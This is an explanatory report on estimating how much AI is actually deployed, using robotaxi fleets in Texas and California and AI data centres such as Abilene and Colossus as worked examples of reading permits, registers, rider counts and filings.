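# Estimating how much AI is really deployed from permits, filings, hiring and purchasing records

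## What deployment means and what makes a public record informative

AI developers publish large figures for what they have put into service, and outsiders can check some of them against permits, registers, satellite images and company filings. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2026 that "well over 500" of its robotaxis were carrying paying customers in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Four months later Texas opened its first official list of driverless commercial vehicles, which included 42 from Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

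These two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because Musk's total included California, while the Texas list covers only commercial driving in that state with no human driver in the car. Electrek did doubt the 500, since independent trackers showed roughly 200 cars across both areas. Data centres raise the same difficulty. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported that in January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre, the first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page in a research group's public database, puts the power available to the data centre's computers at that time at 239 megawatts (MW). Estimating deployment means working out, from records that people mostly keep for other reasons, how much of an AI system is actually in service at a given place and date.

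### Four stages

Deployment has four stages, and a system's size can differ at each. An authorised system has permission to operate. An installed system is physically in place or on a register. An active system is switched on and in service, and a used system is doing work for customers.

Tesla built the Cybercab, a two-seat car, for automated driving. Texas authorises the company rather than a set number of cars, and the company then adds vehicles to its own list (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*), so the authorised number has no fixed limit. By late November 2026 the list held 1,107 Cybercabs, of which riders had logged 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The number in service is harder to establish because a listed car has not necessarily begun to carry passengers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted earlier that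 month (*单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). At that point the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin.

The dated series in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a fuller set of numbers for OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, the first site of its Stargate building programme, as of late April 2026. The plan, which is the nearest thing to an authorised figure, was for eight buildings with 824 MW for computing. Four buildings looked complete from above, which would make 412 MW. But Oracle, which owns the chips, posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which fits only two buildings. Epoch AI puts data centres' average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, so if Abilene was typical, its computers were drawing about 125 to 165 MW. Any of these figures could be defended as the size of Abilene that week, and the largest is at least five times the smallest.

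Going from installed to active takes months and is hard to see from outside. Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. At Abilene, even the date is disputed. Building permits gave March 2026 for the third and fourth buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that they started operating in late May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says they were still offline in June, citing a press release from the site's builder, Crusoe.

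Announcements often fail to distinguish between the stages of deployment. In January 2025 the British company Nscale (2025) "confirmed its first UK data centre" because it had bought a site in Loughton, Essex, which it described as equipped to support 50 MW. By September 2026 the project faced a possible wait until the 2030s for enough electricity, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Microsoft, which would have been the anchor tenant, pulled out, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

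An estimate of deployment also needs to identify who uses the chips. SpaceXAI owns the chips in another Memphis data centre, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of the centre's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Counting chips by owner would credit that capacity to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic.

### The people behind the system

We cannot tell from any of the four stages how much human labour a system needs. A robotaxi is a car that drives itself while carrying paying passengers, with or without a human supervisor on board. Driving is unsupervised when nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, though remote staff may still assist. When Musk gave his figure of 500, Tesla was running some paid rides in Austin with no safety driver, but Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how many.

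Remote staff are even harder to count. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the law behind the Texas list, defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving. It also requires each company to tell the emergency services how to reach a "fleet support specialist" whenever its vehicles are operating. The legislature therefore expected companies to have remote staff, but the law does not require them to report how many. A firm with one specialist for every car and a firm with one for every fifty could have identical entries, so vehicle counts cannot show how much driving work the software has taken over.

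### Units for computing and revenue

Data-centre power figures can refer to either IT power or total facility power, and companies do not always make clear which they mean. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. One Abilene building has about 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 147 MW of total facility power, a ratio of 1.43. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had to convert the developer's figure of 1.4 GW of IT power for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, into roughly 2 GW of total facility power to compare the site with others.

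An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, namely the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the calculation multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, then divides by the H100's own peak:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Each Abilene building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or 127,000 H100-equivalents, so one Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s. H100-equivalents measure what the chips could do at full speed, so idle chips count as much as busy ones.

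Revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its run rate in December is $24 billion, but its revenue for the year is $18 billion.

### Questions to put to any record

How much we can rely on a record depends on who produces it, what happens to someone who misstates it, how hard it would be to fake, what unit it counts, how late it appears and what it leaves out. The Texas list is a good example to judge by these criteria.

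Companies supply the information in the list that the state publishes. An applicant signs a statement that, among other things, its vehicles are insured, carry a recording device and can obey traffic law. After the department approves the application, the company itself adds vehicles to the list and deletes them. The department's page doesn't mention any inspection of the vehicles before approval.

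A company that carries passengers or goods in driverless vehicles without authorisation commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. If it fails to report a material change within 30 days, the department may suspend its authorisation immediately, but must lift the suspension promptly once it receives the update. The law sets no penalty for listing cars that stay parked, so one would expect the list to be too long more often than too short.

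Padding the list of authorised cars would still cost money. Authorisation is free, but every entry is supposed to be a titled, registered and insured car, so a company that wanted a thousand false entries would need a thousand real cars. A remark on an earnings call costs far less, though misleading investors may carry legal risk. The cooling units and substations that analysts look for in satellite images are so expensive that nobody is likely to install them for show.

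The list counts vehicles, so a car that works twenty hours a day gets one line, the same as a car that works two.

Timing affects every record differently. Texas could not enforce its authorisation requirement until 28 May 2026, so the list cannot be used to settle arguments about Tesla's fleet in January. Estimates that analysts draw from satellite images often extend past the date of the last image. Epoch AI's estimate that all eight Abilene buildings were operating by 1 November 2026 rests on high-resolution images that stop in July and on a comparison between two buildings. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch assumed that Building 3 had needed seven more months. But the same page gives late May as Building 3's start date, which is eight months after September and would move Building 8 to late November. Oracle had given no date for the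 last two buildings.

The list also doesn't give the city where a car will operate, and it leaves out private cars in personal use and any robotaxi with a human driver in it. Such omissions can be very large. Epoch AI estimates that its own database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

### Floors, ceilings and the size of an error

An incomplete record can still set a floor (a minimum) or a ceiling (a maximum) on how much is deployed. Riders' sightings of Cybercabs set a floor of 518 on the number that had driven for Tesla in Texas by late November, and the state's list sets a ceiling of 1,107. The floor holds only if riders identified each car correctly, and because sightings accumulate, some of the 518 may since have left service. The ceiling holds only if Tesla runs no unlisted driverless cars commercially.

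Checking an estimate's accuracy requires a reference value, meaning a later or better figure such as an audited account or an official count. Reference values also have weaknesses. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six of the eight Abilene buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", had been handed over to the customer. That is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe, the builder, had reported earlier and that Epoch AI already used. Oracle's statement is good evidence of how many buildings were ready, but weaker evidence of the power in each, because Oracle may have been repeating Crusoe's figure.

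Errors are best stated as the ratio of the estimate to the reference value. An estimate of 200 when the true value is 250 has a ratio of 0.8. Ratios let us compare an error in cars with an error in megawatts. They also treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor as equally large. An estimate of double the true value has a ratio of 2.0 and an estimate of half has a ratio of 0.5, whereas the percentage errors are +100% and −50%. When an estimate is the product of several quantities, their error ratios multiply. If an analyst overstates a site's power by a factor of 1.2 and the computing done per megawatt by a factor of 1.1, the estimate of computing capacity is too high by a factor of 1.32.

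On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the Abilene site's working capacity at 0.6 GW of total facility power. After Oracle's post five days later, it cut the figure to about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*, so the ratio of the first estimate to the revised one was 2.0. That error is much larger than Epoch AI usually reports for its method of estimating power from cooling equipment, where estimates were between 0.77 and 1.18 times the reference values, though its staff had tuned the method on the same data. The Abilene error came from counting two installed buildings as active, not from misjudging how much power a building used.

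### Four ways to misread an accurate record

An accurate record can still fail to support the conclusion that someone draws from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches that cause this. The position paper is about safety comparisons, chiefly whether the reports that regulators collect on automated driving can show that one company's system is safer than another's. It does not estimate safety or fleet size, but each mismatch has a counterpart in estimating the scale of deployment.

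Construct mismatch arises when the thing counted differs from the thing claimed. The paper's example is the disengagement, when the automated system or the test driver switches the system off during testing because of a failure or for safety. A system with few disengagements is not necessarily safe. In estimates of scale, the mismatch usually comes from how a word is used. Tesla uses "Robotaxi" as a brand name, as Electrek pointed out, and puts it on Bay Area cars that the company elsewhere calls a ride-hailing service. A count of Robotaxis may therefore differ from the number of driverless taxis.

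Exposure means the miles, trips or requests over which an event could have happened. A crash count can't be interpreted without it, because a company that drives more has more chances to crash. Safety researchers divide by the miles, but for someone measuring deployment the miles are close to being the answer, and it is a mistake to use a count of cars instead. Early in 2026 Electrek estimated from riders' data that Tesla had no more than two dozen cars active in Austin during the week, and put the service's availability at 19%. In its own safety report, Tesla reported 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October, according to IT之家, or about 2,250 miles a day for the whole city. Crash counts are a poor substitute for mileage, since a rise could come from more driving or from worse driving.

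The third problem Lin and colleagues raise is domain. A safety record from one set of roads, weather and traffic supports claims about those conditions, and extending it to others takes further evidence. The same problem affects fleet sizes. Musk's total combined Austin and the Bay Area, which have different rules about who must be in the car. It also affects estimation methods. Epoch AI estimates power from cooling equipment that is visible from above, but a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A researcher who applied the method to those buildings without adjustment would miss most of what was in them.

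Capture mismatch concerns who logs an event, how they define it and how they handle missing information. Federal crash reports, for instance, can include several entries for one incident, and companies differ in how much they are able to learn about a crash. The paper links this to a governance problem, which is that the operator usually has the best data but also an interest in the result. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could compare its crashes with those of human drivers over 7.14 million miles because it knew its own mileage, which no public crash database contains. Lin and colleagues conclude that operators should disclose their definitions and methods and that others should replicate the results where they can, not that outsiders should ignore such work. Measuring the scale of deployment involves a similar tradeoff. Tesla knows how many paid trips its cars make each day, while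 riders with a tracking site are independent of Tesla but see only the cars that happen to pass them. The Texas list falls between the two because it is a government record that the companies fill in themselves.

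## Vehicle permits and registers, checked against riders' counts

U.S. states differ in whether a company needs permission to sell driverless rides and in what that permission proves. California grants permission in steps, so the step a company has reached is evidence of what its cars can do. Texas grants it in a single step, based largely on the company's own statements, but publishes a list of the cars.

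### What a permit proves

Two agencies regulate automated cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles controls their use on the road and issues three permits. The first allows testing with a safety driver in the car, the second allows testing with nobody in it, and the third, the deployment permit, allows the public to use the cars outside a test. The California Public Utilities Commission controls the carrying of passengers. A company carrying passengers in automated cars needs the same charter-party permit as an ordinary limousine firm, plus a permit under one of the commission's special programmes. The pilot programmes allow only free rides. To sell driverless rides, a company needs the highest permit from each agency.

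Waymo has had the commission's permission to charge for driverless rides since August 2023. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's Bay Area and Los Angeles services each cover more driverless miles a week than Tesla's entire network.

Tesla's permits allow much less. It has long held a permit to test with a driver, and it carries paying passengers in the Bay Area under a charter-party permit. In March 2026 the commission confirmed that Tesla had only this limousine permit and none for automated vehicles, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026). At the end of May Tesla still lacked the approvals for driverless rides in California, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg article.

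A California permit shows what a company may do but gives little idea of how many cars it uses. In late May, Dnistran (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*, put Tesla's Bay Area fleet at roughly 580 cars, all with a driver. The same week, EVXL wrote that the active fleet there had shrunk to single digits. Both could be right if hundreds of cars had given a ride at some point but only a handful did so that week. The difference affects how to read Musk's January claim of "well over 500" robotaxis across Austin and the Bay Area, because nearly all of those cars must have been in California. If Dnistran's figure is sound, Musk's total was plausible as a count of cars that had joined the service, but not as a count of driverless cars.

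In Texas each company needs one authorisation under Senate Bill 2807. Waymo and Tesla each have one, as do smaller operators. On 28 May 2026, the first day of enforcement, the state's list included 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Amazon's Zoox, according to Quartz (2026).

The authorisation proves that a company has vouched for its own cars. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) defines an automated vehicle as one capable of at least Level 4 on the industry's scale, where the system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over. In earlier filings, Tesla described most of its cars as Level 2, which is driver assistance. Quartz noted that Tesla had not explained how it reached Level 4 for the Texas fleet. When a member of the public suggested requiring automated vehicles to pass a driving test, the department replied that this was outside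 its authority.

That exchange comes from TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which contains the programme's rules and the department's answers to comments on the draft. The City of Austin asked whether adding a car to a fleet was a "material" change that a company must report. The department agreed that it was and added this to the rule. Companies generally have 30 days to report such changes, so a car might carry passengers for up to a month before it appears on the list. The list is therefore not a strict upper limit on the number of cars in service. The new wording mentions adding a vehicle but not retiring one.

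Austin also asked what companies would have to tell cities, including fleet sizes and local counts. The department said this too was outside its authority, and the list has no breakdown by city. Austin then asked whether companies need an authorisation before they test cars or map streets. The department declined to give a general rule and said the answer depends on the facts, so some of the listed cars may be there for testing.

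TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes a page where the police can look up any vehicle and the public can check whether a company is authorised. Leaving a working car off the list is therefore risky, but a company can safely leave a parked car on it, because the department says it is unlikely to take enforcement action over concerns that fall short of a risk of serious injury or death.

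### The Texas list from May to November

Reporters compared the first list with Musk's forecasts. Dnistran recalled that in May 2025, a month before the Austin service opened, Musk told CNBC that Tesla would start with about ten cars and "probably be at 1,000 within a few months". According to Insurance Journal, he said that autumn that there would be 500 in Austin alone by the end of the year, then lowered expectations.

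On 28 May 2026 the list showed 42 Tesla cars in the whole state, against 577 from Waymo. About 30 of the Teslas were in Austin, according to Robotaxi Tracker, a website where riders log the cars they see. Musk's target for Austin was about 17 times the number of driverless Teslas there, and his deadline had passed five months earlier. The comparison is a little harsh, since he may have meant to include cars with a safety monitor on board, which the list leaves out.

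Tesla had 476 cars on the list by 22 September, including 285 added in the previous 30 days, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*. That leaves 191 for late August. The next counts, from IT之家 and Hale, are for November.

| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Tesla, total | Tesla Model Y | Tesla Cybercab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 577 | 42 | – | – | Bloomberg Law |
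| about 23 August | – | 191 | – | – | calculated from Lambert |
| 22 September | – | 476 | 409 | 67 | Lambert |
| 17 November, before 3.45 pm | 1,321 | 1,306 | 733 | 573 | calculated from IT之家 |
| 17 November, after 3.45 pm | 1,321 | 1,507 | 734 | 773 | IT之家 |
| 26 November | – | – | – | 1,107 | Hale |

Between May and mid-November, Waymo's entry grew by a factor of 2.3 and Tesla's by a factor of 36. Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, but Waymo soon retook the lead and was 15 cars ahead until the afternoon of 17 November, when Tesla added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y together. Tesla's Cybercab count had been 573 since the end of October. The dates on the list therefore show when Tesla updated its entry, and cars may have started work well before or after.

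Tesla had passed 1,000 listed cars by mid-November, about 17 months after it opened the service. Musk's forecast of 1,000 cars was for a working service, and the list includes cars that have yet to carry anyone, so his forecast was further off than that date suggests. EVXL predicted in May that Tesla would have fewer than 1,000 active unsupervised cars in Texas by the end of 2026, but the list can't be used to check this because it covers all authorised cars, whether or not they are active. It also can't be used to check Musk's much larger forecast, reported by Dnistran, of hundreds of thousands or even a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2026, because he presumably meant private cars, which need no authorisation.

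The figure of 1,107 Cybercabs has better support than the 518 logged by riders, which rests on Hale's article alone. IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026) attributes the 1,107 to TxDMV's data and, like Hale, says that Tesla added 285 on Thanksgiving, 26 November. Those 285 would have raised the earlier 773 only to 1,058, so Tesla must have added another 49 between the two counts. If it added no Model Ys over that period, its total on the list would have reached 1,841.

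### How riders count cars

Robotaxi Tracker produces several numbers, and news articles often quote one without saying which. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, as of April 2026, explains how the site arrives at each.

A signed-in user who spots a new robotaxi submits its licence plate, at least one photograph and the area where it was seen. An administrator checks the plate's format and the photograph, confirms that the car isn't already on the site, then adds it with a "first spotted" date. Later sightings update its "last spotted" date. Users can also log a trip, with a screenshot or photograph as proof. The site keeps test vehicles separate from those carrying customers, and in April it still classed Cybercab prototypes as test vehicles.

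Riders' counts provide a check on Tesla's fleet, but the site's growth chart adds up every Tesla that anyone has spotted, so a car that leaves service stays in the total. When the site models Tesla's mileage, it partly corrects for this by treating a car as active from its first sighting until 30 days after its last. A car that Tesla withdraws today can still count for up to another month, and a working car that nobody photographs for a month drops out. The site takes Waymo's fleet totals from company announcements and press reports because its users have found too few of the cars, so riders' counts are hardly a check on those totals.

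The site's second method uses waiting times, so it does not depend on anyone seeing a car. Software repeatedly checks the wait that Tesla's app quotes at fixed points in each service area, and the site infers how many cars would be needed to explain those waits. If the app quotes four minutes at two places that are twenty minutes' drive apart, there must be at least two cars, because no single car can be four minutes from both.

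The calculation applies this reasoning to the whole area. It takes the median wait at each point over the last 30 minutes, trims extreme values, and converts each wait into a radius, the distance a car could cover in that time on real streets. For the lower bound, the program looks for the largest group of points in which no two could be within reach of the same car. For the upper bound, it places hypothetical cars at the measuring points and looks for the smallest number that would put every point within reach. The published estimate is the geometric mean of the two bounds, the square root of their product. For example, hypothetical bounds of 4 and 9 cars would give an estimate of 6.

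The name "upper bound" is misleading because the real fleet can be larger. The two bounds bracket the smallest fleet that could explain the waiting times. For example, ten cars queuing outside a stadium produce the same short wait there as one. The estimate can also fall when Tesla's cars are busiest. If every car is carrying a passenger, the app offers no car at many points, and the program leaves those points out.

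When Texas published its first list, the tracker showed 39 unsupervised Teslas in the state, as Dnistran reported, close to the list's 42 (a ratio of 0.93). But the tracker counted only 20 cars that had carried passengers in the week to 26 May, according to EVXL, with 14 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston. That may have been a fair measure of the cars in use that week, or riders may have missed half of them. The list was the only available comparison, and it does not record use, so nobody could tell which was true.

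### Estimating the cars that nobody saw

Riders never see every car, but the overlap between two sets of sightings can help to estimate how many they missed. Biologists call the method capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many carry the mark. Robotaxis already have a mark, in the form of a licence plate. A common version of the formula is:

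N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ is the number of different cars seen in the first period, n₂ the number seen in the second, m the number seen in both, and N the estimated size of the fleet.

In an invented example, riders log 60 different cars in one week and 50 the next, and 20 cars appear in both weeks. Those 20 are 40% of the second week's cars, which suggests that the first week's 60 cars were about 40% of the fleet, or 150 cars in all. This method tends to guess too high when the overlap is small, so the formula adds one to each count to correct for that. The corrected estimate is 61 × 51 / 21 − 1, or about 147. The riders have seen 90 different cars, so they have missed roughly 57. Chance still leaves a wide margin, with a 95% interval of about 109 to 186.

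The estimate assumes the fleet stays the same between the two periods, but Tesla's plainly changed in the autumn of 2026. It also assumes riders are equally likely to see every car, which is probably the more damaging error. Suppose a company has 200 cars (again an invented number), but riders photograph only the 40 that work downtown. They might see 30 cars in each of two weeks, with 22 seen in both. The formula would then give 41, which is close to the size of the downtown fleet but only about a fifth of the whole fleet. Robotaxi Tracker's data are likely to have this fault because its users choose where to ride and when to take a photograph.

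Enthusiasts can also bias the estimate upward. Spotting a car that is new to the site is more exciting than logging a familiar one, and the site has leaderboards, so users may look for new plates and ignore those they have already recorded. That would shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. Misread plates also raise it, though checking the photographs should catch most of them. Because the errors push in opposite directions, a capture-recapture estimate from riders' sightings would be useful mainly as a warning that many cars remain unseen.

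### Eight cars in September

On 22 September 2026 Lambert reported that Tesla's active fleet in Austin had fallen to eight vehicles, about as many as on the day the service opened in June 2025. The figure, from Robotaxi Tracker, is the number of cars that riders had seen carrying passengers over the previous seven days. It had been between 20 and 40 for most of the year, and had risen past 100 after Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September.

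Lambert treated this as a real fall and as evidence that the launch had been for show. But he also reported that the many supporters and influencers Tesla had invited to the launch had since left the city. They were the people most likely to record every ride. The count would drop if there were fewer cars or fewer people recording them, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

Mileage provides a partial check on the supposed collapse to eight cars. Tesla reported that its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week to 18 October, 30% more than the week before, as Lambert noted in October. Tesla's figure for the week of the supposed collapse is missing, but if mileage had been growing by 30% every week, it would have been about 153,000 in the week to 20 September. Eight cars would have had to average 114 miles an hour, day and night, to cover that distance in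 a week.

The assumption of steady growth is crude, but it fits Tesla's running totals fairly well. Dow reported on 3 September that the company's robotaxis had driven 1 million miles unsupervised (*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). By 18 October the total was 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). That is an increase of 2.1 million miles in about six and a half weeks. Growth of 30% a week in Austin, with the other cities in proportion, would have added about 2 million. However, DoNews includes California among the states covered, so the later total might contain some miles with a person at the wheel.

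Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, and Quartz put its national fleet at nearly 4,000 cars, or about 975 miles per car per week. At that rate, Tesla would have needed roughly 157 cars to drive 153,000 miles in Austin in a week. This estimate is rough, because Tesla may drive each car more or less than Waymo does, but it is close to another of the tracker's figures. Users had seen 179 of the 476 cars then on the state's list at least once in the previous 30 days.

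Most of the fall from over 100 to eight therefore very likely happened because fewer people were reporting cars. Some of it may have been real, since Tesla could have added cars for launch week and then withdrawn them. The miles without a safety monitor may also include tests and trips without passengers, in which case fewer cars were open to customers than the mileage suggests. All the mileage figures come from Tesla, but it would have had to overstate them several times over for eight to be the right number.

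Something similar had happened in the summer. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported that the Austin fleet had apparently shrunk from about 25 cars in the spring to around 17. At about the same time, Tesla said its unsupervised mileage had grown by double-digit percentages every week for months, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. A fleet that shrinks by a third can drive more miles only if each car drives much farther. It is more likely that riders were recording a smaller share of the cars as the novelty wore off.

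Two further checks could help show whether Tesla had withdrawn cars or fewer people were reporting them, without relying on Tesla's mileage. The first is the waiting-time estimate, which doesn't depend on anyone photographing cars. If Tesla had cut its Austin fleet by nine-tenths, waits should have lengthened or the app should have refused more requests. The second is to look for the missing plates in later reports. If plates that vanished in mid-September turned up again in October, Tesla had probably not withdrawn those cars for good. Detecting their return takes at least three periods of data. Capture-recapture with only two weeks of data would not have helped, because withdrawing cars at random doesn't change the share of the remaining cars whose plates had already been recorded.

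### When the list runs ahead of the service

Hale reported in a late-November headline that riders had spotted fewer than half of Tesla's 1,107 listed Cybercabs. The dates suggest that the gap reflects recent additions to the list rather than idle cars. Until the afternoon of 17 November the list had only 573 Cybercabs, and Tesla added the other 534 over the next nine days. The 518 that riders had logged were 47% of the final total but 90% of the total before those additions.

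The September figures also show tracker users finding cars within weeks of Tesla listing them. Users had matched only 265 of the 476 listed Teslas to plates seen on the road, but Tesla had listed just 191 cars a month earlier, so at least 74 of the 265 must have been recent additions. These sightings don't prove that a car was carrying a paying passenger, since users may log one that is on a test drive or under tow.

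In Dallas, the list preceded the service by about two weeks. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said service would start there in November. IT之家 reported that when Tesla listed 200 Cybercabs on 17 November, the public could ride in one only in Austin, and that a recent video showed more than 50 of them in a Dallas car park. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Cybercabs were operating in both cities by 2 December. The mid-November list therefore overstated the size of the service at the time but correctly indicated where it was heading.

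A fast-growing list includes many cars that have not yet started work, so it is fairer to compare the riders' total with the list from two to four weeks earlier. If the list stops growing and the gap remains, idle cars are the more likely explanation. This test works only while enough people are logging cars. It will be harder to apply as Tesla's fleet spreads into suburbs and new cities, where a robotaxi may carry passengers for weeks before anyone photographs its plate.

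## Mileage, disengagement, crash and recall reports

Riders will share fewer sightings as robotaxis spread, but companies will still have to report to regulators. In California, they report test miles and disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the trips and mileage of their passenger services to the Public Utilities Commission. Nationwide, they send crash reports and recall filings to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Regulators collect these records to monitor safety, and some are much better evidence of scale than others.

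### Test miles and disengagements

Since 2014, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads have had to report each year how far the cars drove and how often a safety driver took over (a disengagement). The cars drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports exclude simulation, private roads, other states and any system below Level 3, the first level at which the system drives rather than assists a human driver. They also exclude miles and disengagements under deployment permits, and so most of Waymo's commercial service.

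This last omission can reverse the apparent trend. In the year to November 2024, companies logged 4,498,066 test miles, less than half of the previous year's total, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). But Waymo's passenger service drove about 15.3 million miles over the same twelve months, based on the sum of monthly figures from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles robotaxi companies' regulatory filings. It drove 7.5 times as far in the last of those months as in the first. In the following year it drove 61.6 million miles, more than six times all companies' combined test mileage that year.

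Test mileage is more useful for a company that has not yet started a commercial service in the state. Zoox reported 1,213,646 test miles in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. If each car had driven as far as the average Waymo, about 975 miles a week, Zoox would have needed 24 cars. Test cars probably work shorter hours than taxis, so its test fleet was likely larger.

The number of disengagements is almost useless for estimating scale, and the usual measure of quality, miles per disengagement, is hard to interpret. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A year later the figures were 29,945 and 28,520, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The two companies looked almost equally capable, and both appeared to have more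 than doubled their performance in a year. Our World in Data notes that Cruise stopped operating in late 2023 because of safety and regulatory problems. Waymo went on to expand, a difference the earlier rates did not predict.

One reason is that the rate depends on where a company tests. Suppose a system averages one disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet streets and one every 2,000 miles downtown. A company that tests only on quiet streets will report about 20,000 miles per disengagement. If it moves half its driving downtown, it can expect 5.5 disengagements in 20,000 miles, or one about every 3,600 miles. Its reported miles per disengagement will fall by more than four-fifths even though the software hasn't changed.

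Disengagement rates also depend on the purpose of the testing. Engineers looking for weaknesses will send cars to the junctions that cause trouble, while those rehearsing for a launch will stick to the launch routes. Companies also set their own threshold for taking over. If one firm tells its test drivers to intervene at the first doubt and another has them wait until there is a danger, the more cautious firm will report the higher rate.

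Nuro's cars drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but only 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog. The group took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. It could be, but a company would also expect more disengagements if it were moving its software into a new vehicle or driving on harder streets. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

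### What a report of zero miles means

In 2025 Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. CBT News put Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven regulatory approvals in that period.

Tesla carried passengers in the Bay Area in 2025 with a driver in each car, but those miles don't appear in the DMV's reports, presumably because Tesla treats the software as Level 2 driver assistance, which falls below the reporting threshold. They don't appear in the state's robotaxi trip data either, because Tesla's charter-party permit requires no quarterly filing, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

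A report of zero test miles is therefore not evidence of how many cars a company has on the road. It is much better evidence of how close the company is to a driverless service, because California expects applicants to log test miles as they move up through its permits. According to EVXL, Musk spent more than a year telling investors that driverless robotaxis in California were months away. Investors had good reason to doubt him, because Tesla had reported none of the test miles that normally come first.

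### California's replacement for disengagements

In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with several other reporting requirements. Lin and colleagues write that the state has since adopted regulations that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements, and they caution against comparing figures from before and after the change.

Under the proposal, companies would report hard braking during tests. They would count each time a car braked at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles an hour), on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Because sensors can measure all of this, the count would depend on the choice of roads but not on how nervous a test driver was. Companies would also report cars that became immobilised, system failures, and notices from police officers about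 traffic violations.

The most valuable item for measuring scale is the requirement to report miles driven during deployment as well as testing. A company's mileage would then no longer disappear from the DMV's reports when its service becomes commercial. Tesla's supervised cars would presumably still be missing as long as the company treats them as Level 2.

### Trips and miles in California's passenger services

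The utilities commission's quarterly data are the closest thing to a public measure of robotaxi use. Each company reports its completed trips and the miles driven in three periods: while waiting for a request (period 1), on the way to a pick-up (period 2), and with a passenger on board (period 3).

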